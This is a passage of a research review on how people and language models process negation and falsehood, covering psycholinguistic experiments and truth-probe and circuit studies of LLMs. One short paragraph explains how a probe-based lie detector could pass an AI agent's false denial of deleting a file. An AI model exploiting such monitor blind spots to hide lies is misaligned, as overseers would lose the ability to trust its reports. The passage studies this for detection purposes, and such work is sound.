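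The final ratings of negated phrases varied more than those of affirmative phrases and were nearer the middle of the scale. The rating for "not bad" moved towards the rating for "good" but never reached it.

Something that is not bad may be merely average, so a rating in the middle is a sensible reading of the phrase. It doesn't show that people fail to reverse a meaning when they should, as with "The door is not closed", which means the door must be open. The phrases also had no truth value, since nobody said what was or wasn't good. The experiment is therefore evidence about negation, and only indirectly about how people judge a statement false.

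In a further experiment, 26 people read similar phrases while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity, using magnetoencephalography (MEG). Zuanazzi and colleagues trained a classifier on these recordings, much as others train a probe on a language model's activations. From the affirmative phrases, the classifier learned to tell adjectives such as "bad" and "quiet" from ones such as "good" and "loud". They then tested it on negated phrases.

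The classifier's AUROC stayed above chance (0.5) in several periods between 130 and 550 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, so "not bad" still looked more like "bad" than like "good". If "not" had turned "bad" into "good", the classifier would have given reversed answers and its AUROC would have fallen below 0.5.

This evidence only partly supports the title's claim that negation mitigates a representation rather than inverting it. A classifier could not distinguish the two kinds of adjective after about 560 milliseconds, even when affirmative and negated phrases were pooled. The cursor did not turn towards the opposite adjective until 700 milliseconds or later. The MEG recordings rule out an early inversion, but they don't show what the brain represented while people were changing their answers.

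The evidence that negation weakens the representation is also modest. A classifier trained on phrases with and without negation did significantly worse on the negated ones only between 130 and 190 milliseconds (p = 0.04). Activity in the beta band, between 12 and 30 cycles per second, was also stronger while people read negated phrases. Other researchers have linked this activity to holding back an action, so the result fits Cheng and Huang's idea that people suppress an answer. But beta activity has other functions too, so it is only indirect evidence of suppression.

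### Does context remove the cost?

The psychologist Peter Wason argued in the 1960s that negation is hard mainly when there is no mistaken belief to correct. People rarely say "A sparrow is not a vehicle" outside a laboratory, for example, because nobody thinks a sparrow is a vehicle. On this view, the experiments above measure how people process sentences that would be odd in ordinary conversation.

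Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg tested this in 2008 by recording the N400 for negated sentences that someone might actually say. One said that scuba-diving isn't very dangerous with proper equipment, which is informative because people might think it is. In sentences like this, the N400 was larger for words that made the sentence false, just as in affirmative sentences. In negated sentences that served no purpose, such as one saying that bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous, the N400 did not differ between true and false versions. So Fischler and colleagues' result depends partly on their choice of sentences, and readers can use "not" within a few hundred milliseconds when the negation has an obvious purpose.

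People also judge negated sentences differently if they have time to prepare. Tversky (1975), in *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, showed that people keep a sentence in verbal form when the picture appears with it, but turn it into a mental picture when the comparison comes later. With "Star isn't above plus", they can imagine a plus above a star and compare that with what they see. When the sentence appeared five seconds before the picture, people judged true negatives as quickly as true affirmatives, and false negatives as quickly as false affirmatives. Negation no longer added to the measured time, presumably because people had already processed it while they were waiting.

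In 1980, Nancy Mathews and colleagues timed reading separately from judgement and found two groups of people. One group spent longer reading negated sentences, then judged them as quickly as affirmative ones. The other group read them faster but took longer to judge them and showed the usual interaction between truth and polarity, so an average over both groups would describe neither.

This kind of preparation works best when only one situation would make the sentence true. If a door is not closed, we can picture it open, but a coat that is not red could be any other colour, so there is no single picture to prepare. The shortcut works for the star and plus only because one is always above the other. When experimenters added pictures with the symbols side by side, fewer people used it.

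On the two-step account, true negatives take longer to process than false ones because the inner proposition of a true negative doesn't match the picture. Context alone doesn't explain this difference, since a negated sentence that is merely odd should be odd whether it is true or false.

The linguists Ye Tian and Richard Breheny propose a way to reconcile the two accounts. They argue that readers work out why someone would say a sentence as well as what it means. Without other clues, "The banana is not peeled" suggests that someone thought it might be. The reader therefore thinks about a peeled banana, and may check the sentence in two steps. On this view, the first step comes from guessing the context, so a different context can remove it.

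An online experiment tested this by putting a question before each statement. Participants saw two objects, for example one peeled and one unpeeled. In some trials, the question was "Is the apple peeled?" and the answer was "It isn't". In others, the question was "Which one isn't peeled?" and the answer was "The apple". Both answers mean that the apple is not peeled, but only the first question directs attention to a peeled apple.

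After "Is the apple peeled?", people took longer to respond to false affirmatives than to true ones, but about as long for true negatives (2,704 milliseconds) as for false ones (2,658 milliseconds). We would expect this if some people used two steps and others one. After "Which one isn't peeled?", people took longer to respond to false statements than to true ones, whether affirmative or negated. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 34 showed the two-step pattern after the first kind of question but not after the second.

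This is good evidence that two-step checking is optional, but the two questions differed in timing as well as context. In "Which one isn't peeled?", the "not" came in the question, which appeared for a second and a half before the answer and the picture. After "Is the apple peeled?", it came in the answer, at the same time as the picture. People may have used one step after the first question because they had more time to process the "not", as in Tversky's experiment. People also took longer to check negated statements than affirmative ones after both kinds of question, so a helpful context did not remove all of the delay caused by negation.

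### Falsehood without the cost of negation

In the experiments that removed the two-step pattern, people either had five seconds to prepare or read a question that already contained the negation. They were slower on false sentences than on true ones, whether affirmative or negative, which is what we would expect if falsehood itself added time. In Clark and Chase's model, falsehood adds no time of its own, and the differences between true and false sentences cancel out across affirmatives and negatives. In Tversky's experiment, falsehood still added time even though negation no longer did.

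Negation and falsehood make sentences harder to process in different ways. Negation requires people to work out what "not" does to a proposition, and they can do some of that work before they see the picture they will check the sentence against. It also produces most of the errors. Falsehood means that the sentence doesn't fit the facts, which people can't discover until they see the picture. Falsehood usually adds less difficulty than negation. That difficulty could come from a mismatch with what people expected to see, or from pressing the "false" button, so it doesn't show that the mind has a special mark for "false".

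An experiment needs equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences to measure an asymmetry between truth and falsehood. If all the sentences are affirmative, researchers can't distinguish difficulty caused by mismatch from difficulty caused by falsehood.

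## What does negation do to a model's truth direction?

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value, so a truth probe should give "Paris is in France" a high score and "Paris is not in France" a low one. Researchers trained the first truth probes almost entirely on affirmative sentences. An affirmative sentence is true exactly when it would be true with any "not" removed, so these sentences could not determine which of the two properties a probe learned.

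### Probes that fail on "not"

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, using activations from three late layers. They negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes on two sets of these, one about science and one about companies. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about half the time. The probes did worse than that in five of the six combinations of layer and test set.

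Adding negated sentences to the training data did not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the affirmative sets plus 550 negated statements about companies, then tested them on the negated science statements. The probes still did poorly, even though the training data included the affirmative version of every test sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some property that coincides with truth in the training data but not in general, and suggested "true and contains no negation" as one possibility.

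That particular property would not put a probe below chance. A probe that read it would label every negated sentence false, and would be right about half the time. To do worse, a probe has to rank negated sentences the wrong way round. All three probes in this table would be perfect on affirmative sentences:

| What the probe reads | True affirmative | False affirmative | True negative | False negative | AUROC on negated sentences |
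|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence is true | high | low | high | low | 1 |
| The sentence would be true without "not" | high | low | low | high | 0 |
| The sentence is true and has no "not" | high | low | low | low | 0.5 |

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried Burns and colleagues' label-free method on pairs of a statement and its negation. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. A probe could get this result by detecting only whether the sentence contains "not". It would give every affirmative sentence a 1 and every negated sentence a 0, so the two probabilities in each pair would add up to one and neither would be near 0.5. This probe would have the lowest possible loss and be right half the time, unless the researcher first removed the average difference between the two groups.

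### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained these failures with two directions. The general direction, t_G, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, separates affirmative statements correctly and negated ones the wrong way round. In their model, the activation for a statement is

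a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation over the set the statement belongs to, such as negated statements about cities. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product τp is +1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed, so t_P tracks the truth of the affirmative content (the second row of the table above).

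Suppose that t_G is (2, 0) and t_P is (0, 3), and that we have subtracted the average of each set. We can then train one difference-of-means probe on the affirmative statements alone and another on all four:

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (2, 3) | 26 | 8 |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | +1 | (−2, −3) | −26 | −8 |
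| Paris is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −10 | 8 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−2, 3) | 10 | −8 |

Training on only the affirmative statements gives the direction (4, 6), which mixes t_G with t_P. This direction separates the affirmative statements by a wide margin but misclassifies both negated ones. When training includes both kinds, the t_P parts cancel and leave (4, 0), which classifies all four statements correctly.

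The affirmative-trained probe gives a true negated statement a score of 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²), which here is 2 × (4 − 9) = −10. The probe therefore reverses on negated statements whenever t_P is longer than t_G. The general direction t_G is still present in the activations, so a reversed probe does not show that the model lacks that direction.

Vicidomini measured nearly the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine similarity between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415, compared with −0.385 in the example above.

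This two-direction model would fit any language model on a single topic. After we subtract the set averages, only two differences between true and false remain, one for affirmative statements and one for negated ones. We can always describe both by taking half their sum as t_G and half their difference as t_P. The two-direction model is informative only because the same t_G and t_P work for many topics. *Truth is Universal* reports that they do in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and that a classifier built on them told simple true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy.

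That classifier is called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It measures each statement's position along t_G and along a second direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences, then fits an ordinary classifier to those two numbers. TTPD was 95 percent accurate on scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced the lies, compared with 79 percent for an ordinary linear probe.

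TTPD's advantage may not carry over to other data. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, used truth probes to check whether models' denials of sentience were sincere. They trained several kinds of probe on affirmative and negated yes–no questions with known answers, and tested them in eight models. The ordinary linear probe was substantially more accurate than TTPD. If the training data contains enough negated sentences, a linear probe may be able to find a suitable direction without explicit information about polarity.

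Other researchers have also found a direction that works for both polarities. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G in Qwen3-32B on statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, half of them negated. t_G had an AUROC of 1 within the affirmative statements and within the negated ones.

Negation may not be the only thing that reverses part of a truth direction. If a model had a similar direction that switched sign for French sentences, a probe trained only on English would include it without anyone noticing. When a reader raised this possibility, Bürger agreed that t_G could be a combination of other features. His evidence against it is that t_G still worked on new topics, new types of statement and sentences that ended in different punctuation.

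The second direction, t_P, reflects how truth combines with "not" rather than a separate falsehood signal. In the equation, τ multiplies both directions, so within each polarity a false statement is the exact mirror image of a true one. The equation also does not cover statements that are neither true nor false, so fitting it cannot show whether falsehood has its own signal.

### The balance changes from layer to layer

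Bürger and colleagues analysed each model at a single layer. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on other affirmative sentences. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. They began to work on both kinds of sentence in the middle layers.

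The two directions changed along with this. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in activations, and t_G for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33 percent. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. This roughly fits the worked example, which predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements should reverse on negated ones while t_P is larger and recover once t_G overtakes it. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

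They also say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, which isn't quite right. All affirmative sentences have the same polarity, so a probe that detected only polarity could not tell the true ones from the false ones. The early probes did this almost perfectly, so they must have detected something about the sentences' content. It could be whether Paris is in France, or just whether "Paris" and "France" often occur together. Sentences about cities and their countries can't separate the two, because the true pairings are also the ones that often occur together. False sentences with closely associated words, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", would be a better test.

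Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found large differences between models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on:

- none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B
- four in Llama-2-13B and in Llama-3.1-8B
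- five in Llama-3.1-70B
- all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

Bao and colleagues found that the kind of probe made almost no difference in the more capable models. They therefore attribute the failures to the models, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed them to the probes. Bao and colleagues also showed that the probes do not create the truth direction. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1 on the trained model.

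This is good evidence that something about how models handle negation improves with capability, but it doesn't show that the weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. Whether a probe transfers from affirmative to negated statements depends on which of t_G and t_P is larger. In Vicidomini's 1.5-billion-parameter model, transfer failed almost completely, yet a general direction separated true negated statements from false ones well.

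Bao and colleagues also tested each model at one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so success on four of six topics may just mean that the transition was further along for some topics than for others. For Llama-2-7B, only the translation statements had a clear best layer. A fairer comparison would report the layer at which t_G overtakes t_P in each model.

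Depth and model size may have similar effects. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an author of *The Geometry of Truth* reported that truth probes generalised better in larger Llama 2 models. He suggested that larger models develop more general abstractions, and that abstractions may also become more general from early to late layers within a single model. Poulis and colleagues' results fit the suggestion about layers.

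### Models that represent the truth but don't use it

A model can represent the truth of a negated statement and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with answers in six base models, trained only to predict text, and in their post-trained versions, trained further to act as assistants. Laubrock scored the answers with signal detection theory.

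The probes classified negated statements as true or false with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, including base models. Laubrock applied the probes at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The information was therefore available at that point, but several base models' answers reflected it only after post-training.

To find where the repair happened, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other, and found that the change came from weights in the middle layers. Laubrock then swapped activations between the two versions and found that, from about halfway up the network, the change was carried by the tokens of the question and answer cue, which follow the statement. In lower layers, the statement's own activations also contributed, strongly in one of the four models traced. Most of the change was therefore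 in how the model used its representation of the statement, though the representation itself changed somewhat.

Post-training doesn't always help in this way. In the same study, the models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average.

A probe trained and tested only on negated statements could score perfectly even if the model had ignored the "not", because the probe could detect whether the affirmative version is true and reverse the label. The stricter test is whether one direction separates true from false statements in both affirmative and negated form, as t_G does. But Laubrock's results are a reason not to infer too much about a model's representations from its answers, since a base model that accepts "Paris is not in France" may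 still represent the sentence as false.

### How a model processes "not"

Probes show what information is present at a layer, but not which components put it there. To identify those components, researchers switch components off or replace their outputs and see how the model's predictions change. The components that matter most here are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward layers, which process each token's activation separately.

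Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared the probability of an answer that fits, such as "mammal", with that of one that would fit without the "not", such as "frog". The models gave the correct answer the higher probability in 92 to 97 percent of affirmative cases but only 45 to 58 percent of negated ones. Adding "not" moved the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95 percent of pairs, though even a drop from 99 to 98 percent for "frog" would count. In about half of all pairs, the shift was too small to make the fitting answer more likely than the other.

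They then traced what happens in Llama-3.1-8B:

1. By layer 4, attention heads have copied information about "not" to the phrase it negates.
2. Around layer 14, attention heads carry a combined representation of "not" and the phrase to the last token. For "not a gas", their output makes "solid" more likely. It also makes words for the negated concept less likely, but this is less common.
3. Around layer 17, other heads promote the answer that would be right without the "not". Zhou and colleagues call these shortcut heads.
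4. Feed-forward layers from about 17 to 25 promote words that fit the negated phrase.

The shortcut heads explain part of the low accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues stopped the later attention heads from reading the rest of the sentence, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral-7B. They picked the best layer after seeing the results, so these gains are probably somewhat too high.

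Zhou and colleagues conclude that models mainly construct a meaning for "not Y" and only secondarily suppress Y. They looked at the ten words that attention promoted or suppressed most at each of nine layers, and had another language model judge whether any were relevant. More than 80 percent of the sentences had promoted words related to "not Y", while over 30 percent had suppressed words related to Y. This comparison is biased towards construction, because far more words count as "not in Asia" than as "in Asia". Their finding that both effects peak at layer 14 is more convincing, because switching off attention around that layer also caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

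Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, put more weight on suppression. They asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated version 37 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these failures may be due to the oddness of the negated question, which hardly anyone would ask.

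In Gemma 3-12B, Google's open model, information about "not" first reaches the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of") and then, in layers 22 to 25, the last token. There it shifts the activation in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting this shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases. Three changes follow from the shift:

- Some attention heads read less from "Spain", so they contribute less support for "Madrid".
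- Other heads read more from "the capital of", which supports city names in general.
- Certain feed-forward neurons promote a favourite city, such as Paris.

One head in layer 31 shows how this can fail. The share of its attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 percent when the model successfully changed its answer, but only from 38 to 17 percent when the model repeated it. The model also repeated its answer more often when it had been more confident in its first answer, and when that answer was its top alternative.

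These neurons tend to promote the same answer regardless of which answer they are supposed to replace. The model weakens "Madrid" and strengthens "Paris", with no sign of a step that identifies "Madrid" and rules it out. This makes the process fragile, but training can strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma to shift its preferences further when it was more confident in its original answer. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58 to 97 percent on questions from the dataset used for training, and from 47 to 85 percent on five other datasets.

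Both studies found that models add to the prediction as well as subtract from it, and that "not" acts first on nearby words. They differ on which effect is larger, perhaps because they used different kinds of questions. "Not a gas" leaves two familiar alternatives, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands, so the model has less to construct in that case.

Evidence from GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, is harder to interpret. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) located the main effects of negation in a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Switching these heads off made the model less sensitive to negation on the paper's own sentences, but slightly more sensitive on an outside benchmark. The heads clearly affect how the model handles "not", but they don't seem to have one consistent function.

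### Does the model build the affirmative content first?

The results from Llama-3.1-8B resemble the two-step account of how people understand negation. In people, an early brain response reflects the affirmative content, and the final judgement reflects the whole sentence. The same shift occurs between the model's early and later layers.

Zhou and colleagues studied the base version of the model that Poulis and colleagues probed, so we can roughly combine their results. Information about "not" reaches the negated phrase by layer 4, but at the full stop, probes trained on affirmative sentences remain reversed until layer 10. So information about "not" is available well before the truth of the whole sentence dominates the activation.

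A linear probe could not separate true sentences from false ones if an activation recorded only whether the affirmative content is true and whether the sentence contains "not". The probe could only add a score for each. The two true sentences, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Italy", would then have the same total as the two false ones, "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is not in France", because each pair contains one true content, one false content and one "not". So the true sentences could not both outscore the false ones. For t_G to exist, the model must have combined the two pieces of information. The growth of t_G between layers 7 and 16 is the best evidence that the model processes the affirmative content first.

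This order of layers differs from the order in time that psychologists measure, because every token passes through all 32 layers whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. A difficult "not" therefore doesn't delay the answer as it does in people. The full stop comes last in the sentence, but at layer 7 it can use only what was computed at earlier words by layer 6. If a combined meaning for "not in Australia" formed at layer 14 of that phrase, it would not yet be available to the full stop at layer 7.

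The circuit studies give less support to a two-step account. If a model first worked out "Madrid" and then rejected it, there should be a strong signal for "Madrid" that a later component cancels. Yoon and colleagues found that the model retrieves "Madrid" less strongly in the first place. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the shortcut heads that promote the affirmative answer come after the heads that carry the negated meaning, the opposite of the order in the two-step account. However, both teams studied how models choose the next word, while Poulis and colleagues studied how a model represents a finished statement. A model could handle "not" differently in the two tasks.

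Nieuwland and Kuperberg found that readers can use "not" almost immediately when the sentence has an obvious purpose. Yoon and colleagues cite this study but draw too sharp a contrast between their model and people, who they say retrieve the original meaning and use it to decide what to exclude. None of these model studies varied the purpose of the negation. A direct comparison would be to put a question such as "Which city isn't in France?" before the statement and check whether the reversed signal in the early layers disappears.

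In affirmative sentences, a signal for mismatched content can be mistaken for a falsehood signal, as the N400 could be, and it can also be the largest signal in the data. Vicidomini extracted the main direction of difference from pairs of true and false sentences of both polarities, without using polarity labels. That direction was almost identical to t_P (cosine similarity 0.959) and had little in common with t_G (0.157).

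A lie detector built on such a direction would fail on denials. Suppose an AI agent truthfully reports, "I did not delete the file." The affirmative version, "I deleted the file," is false, so the detector would flag the honest report. If the agent had deleted the file, its denial would be a lie, and the detector would pass it as true.

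## Do people accept a statement before they can reject it?

People who learn that a statement is false have to remember both the statement and that it is false. Memory could do this by marking false statements and leaving true ones unmarked, or by marking both. Psychologists have been trying since 1990 to find out which system people use. A language model could likewise have a signal for falsehood alone, or signals for both truth and falsehood.

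### Two ways to label a library

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the mind to a library that has to tell fiction from non-fiction. The librarian could put red tags on fiction and blue tags on non-fiction, or she could tag only the fiction. Tagging only the fiction saves a lot of work if most of the books are non-fiction, but she would take a newly arrived novel for non-fiction because it has no tag yet.

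Gilbert and colleagues named the two systems after seventeenth-century philosophers. René Descartes thought that people can consider an idea without taking a view on it, and then decide whether to accept or reject it. Baruch Spinoza thought that people accept an idea in the act of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards. As accounts of memory, they differ in how many states a stored statement can have:

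- The Cartesian account has three states: untagged, tagged true and tagged false. People have no view on an untagged statement.
- The Spinozan account has two states: untagged and tagged false. People believe every untagged statement, so a claim they have checked and confirmed looks the same in memory as one they have only read.

Given enough time, both systems produce the same answers. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to interrupt people after they understand a statement but before they store the verdict on it:

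| Account | Interrupted while storing "true" | Interrupted while storing "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Spinozan | No tag, so they believe it (correctly) | No tag, so they believe it (wrongly) |
| Cartesian | No tag, so they have no view | No tag, so they have no view |

On the Spinozan account, interruption should make people mistake false statements for true ones without impairing their memory of true ones. On the Cartesian account, it should impair memory of both equally, and people should say that they don't know. If the experimenter accepts only "true" or "false", people who don't know have to guess, and the results then depend on which answer they tend to guess.

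### Gilbert's experiments

In the first experiment, 35 students read statements about invented words that they believed were Hopi, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Afterwards they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" with "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen". The percentages of each answer were:

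| Label | Interrupted | "True" | "False" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | no | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| True | yes | 58 | 17 | 25 |
| False | no | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| False | yes | 33 | 35 | 32 |

Interruption reduced correct answers about false statements by 20 percentage points and hardly changed those about true statements, as the Spinozan account predicts. But students called the false statements "true" only 12 points more often. The other 8 points were answers of "no information" or "never seen", which we would expect if some statements had ended up with no verdict. The 12-point rise also fell just short of significance (p = 0.067), and each student saw only two interrupted statements of each kind.

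If people treat new statements as true only because most of what they hear is true, they should be able to switch to a sceptical default when they know a falsehood is coming. The second experiment tested this with videos of smiling men. A label shown before or after each face told the participants, all women, whether the man was really happy. Interruption reduced correct answers about the insincere faces from 65 to 35 percent, while correct answers about the sincere faces went from 60 to 65 percent. Showing the label first made no detectable difference. However, the analysis included only 18 people, each of whom saw one interrupted face for each combination of label and order, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

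In the third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then judged statements about it. They had speed-read some of these statements a few seconds earlier without judging them. Speed-reading raised accuracy on true statements from 91.6 to 95.9 percent and lowered it on false ones from 83.1 to 75.5 percent. Gilbert and colleagues infer that reading a false statement left the students with a representation of it as true. But Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025) point out in their review of this research, *Processing of veracity cues*, that repetition alone makes people more likely to judge a statement true. The students may have found the statements familiar without ever believing them.

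Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then studied decisions instead of memory in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants acted as judges and read reports of robberies, with true statements in black and false ones in red. One false statement, in an example from Marsh and Yang (2017), was that the robber had a gun. The false statements made the crime sound worse in one report and milder in the other. Some participants also had to search for digits while they read the false statements.

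Participants who could concentrate mostly ignored the red text. They recommended 7.03 years in prison when it made the crime sound worse and 6.03 when it made the crime sound milder, according to the online essay collection Read the Sequences. Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, reports that only the distracted participants gave harsher sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse. In another of the 1993 experiments, time pressure similarly increased the effect of false information on how much people liked a student.

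These results are harder to attribute to guessing, because participants were not asked to recall a label. They are good evidence that ignoring false information takes effort, but weaker evidence that accepting information takes none. Participants did the digit search only during the false statements, so the design could not show whether distraction also weakens acceptance of true ones.

### Is belief a reflex?

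In *Thinking is Believing*, Mandelbaum (2014) develops these findings into a general theory. He argues that people immediately and involuntarily believe every proposition they think of. The belief may be weak, but it is strong enough to affect behaviour. A separate system handles rejection and requires effort, so tiredness or distraction impairs rejection but not acceptance. He suggests that thought evolved from perception, which is usually accurate, and that the ability to reject information came later.

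Most people would say they can consider the sentence "Dogs are made of paper" without believing it, even briefly. Mandelbaum replies that we have little direct access to our beliefs. We know what we consciously endorse, but we may already have accepted a proposition automatically. This reply is coherent, but it makes the theory harder to test. If people can sincerely deny something they believe, the only evidence left is indirect effects on behaviour, which usually have other explanations.

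Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from experiments in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. People told they had done well still thought they were good at the task after the experimenter explained that the scores were made up. Daniel Wegner and colleagues found the same effect in 1985 when they warned people before the task that the scores would be false, which suggests that the effect isn't just due to beliefs being hard to give up.

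Mandelbaum uses this result to argue against the idea that people merely follow a rule of thumb to believe what they hear, because people can usually stop using a rule of thumb when told it doesn't apply. Peters points out that the participants may have forgotten the warning, or failed to apply it while they were busy with the notes. Mandelbaum himself says that the task was fast and left people without the energy to override false beliefs. If so, the experiment shows what people do under strain, and they may respond differently when rested.

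Peters extends this criticism to all the experiments that used distraction. People might remain neutral about a statement while they have attention to spare, and accept it only when they don't. This would produce the same results as automatic belief followed by a failure to reject. To tell the two explanations apart, we need evidence of belief in people who are not distracted, or of rejection in people who are.

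Mandelbaum also holds that rejecting a thought is part of negating it, so people should process "not" only after they have understood and accepted the affirmative version. The experiments in which readers used "not" within a few hundred milliseconds, when the negation had an obvious purpose, are evidence against this claim. The rest of his theory could be true even if this claim is false.

### Rejection without effort

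Gilbert's participants knew nothing about twyrins or glarks, so they had no prior knowledge to use in rejecting a statement. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann repeated the design with statements that people could check against what they already knew, such as "Soft soap is edible". Distraction did not lead people to accept the false ones. In case participants were working out the answers during the final test, the researchers also limited the time they had to respond. The limit reduced accuracy much less for statements that participants had already seen while distracted than for new ones, which suggests that they had rejected the false statements on first reading.

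In a further experiment, Richter and colleagues showed people three-word statements, some true and some false, one word at a time in quick succession. People only had to say whether the last word was spelled correctly. They were faster and more accurate at saying "correct" when the statement was true, and at saying "incorrect" when it was false. They had no reason to assess the statement, yet its truth value affected their answers. A Spinozan could still insist that people first accepted the statement very briefly, but would have to give up the claim that rejection always takes effort.

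Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov argued in 2005 that Gilbert's statements were a special case for another reason. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing about what a twyrin is, so there is little point in remembering it. They showed people faces paired with statements and varied how informative each statement would be if false. "This person owns a television" is informative when false because nearly everyone owns one, while "This person walks barefoot to work" is uninformative when false because hardly anyone does. Distraction made people misremember false statements as true only when the falsehood was uninformative. When it was informative, distraction affected true and false statements equally.

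Mandelbaum objects that people can't know whether a falsehood would be informative until they have understood the statement, and by then they should already have believed it. He suggests that people think longer about someone with no television, and so remember the falsehood better. His explanation is plausible, but it also counts against Gilbert's experiments. If the amount of thought people give a falsehood can remove the asymmetry, then too little thought about uninformative falsehoods could have produced it.

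Hasson and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on memory. After reading a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", people had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was an English word. They recognised "optimist" faster if the statement had been labelled true than if it had no label. On the Spinozan account, the label should make no difference. A Spinozan could reply that confirmation strengthens a belief people already have, but people would then need some record of the confirmation in memory, which comes close to a "true" tag.

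### What raw answers hide

When people can't remember whether a statement was true, they guess, and a tendency to guess "true" can look like a tendency to believe. Suppose people remember whether a statement was labeled true or false half the time, and otherwise guess "true" 80 percent of the time. They will be right about 90 percent of true statements and 60 percent of false ones. If distraction reduces their memory for both labels from 50 to 30 percent, their scores fall to 86 percent on true statements and 44 percent on false ones. Distraction then seems to affect mainly the false statements, even though it reduced memory for both labels equally.

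The experiment with smiling faces shows how hard it is to separate guessing from belief. Participants could answer only "true" or "false", and after an interruption they called 65 percent of both the sincere and the insincere faces true, so their answers didn't depend on the labels. A Spinozan would say that none of the interrupted faces had a "false" tag, so they all looked sincere. The Cartesian explanation is that people had lost both kinds of label and were guessing. This requires the extra assumption that people prefer "true" when they guess, since participants who were not interrupted showed no such preference. But guessing "true" can be sensible for people who have no idea, because most statements they encounter are true.

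Chris Street and Alan Kingstone tested the effect of forcing people to choose and, according to Antes and colleagues, found a truth bias only when people could not answer "unsure". They explain this with what they call an informed Cartesian account, in which people can remain undecided but use whatever they know about the situation if they have to answer. Their finding is a problem for the experiment with faces, but it doesn't explain the result with invented words, because people in that experiment could answer "no information".

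Gilbert and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing. They noted that when students wrongly claimed to remember statements they had never seen, they called these statements false more often than true (8 against 3 percent). The students also answered no more slowly about interrupted statements, so they did not seem less certain of them. Neither point is decisive, because people may guess differently about a statement they recognise than about one they don't, and someone who knows they have forgotten may guess straight away.

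### Separating memory from guessing

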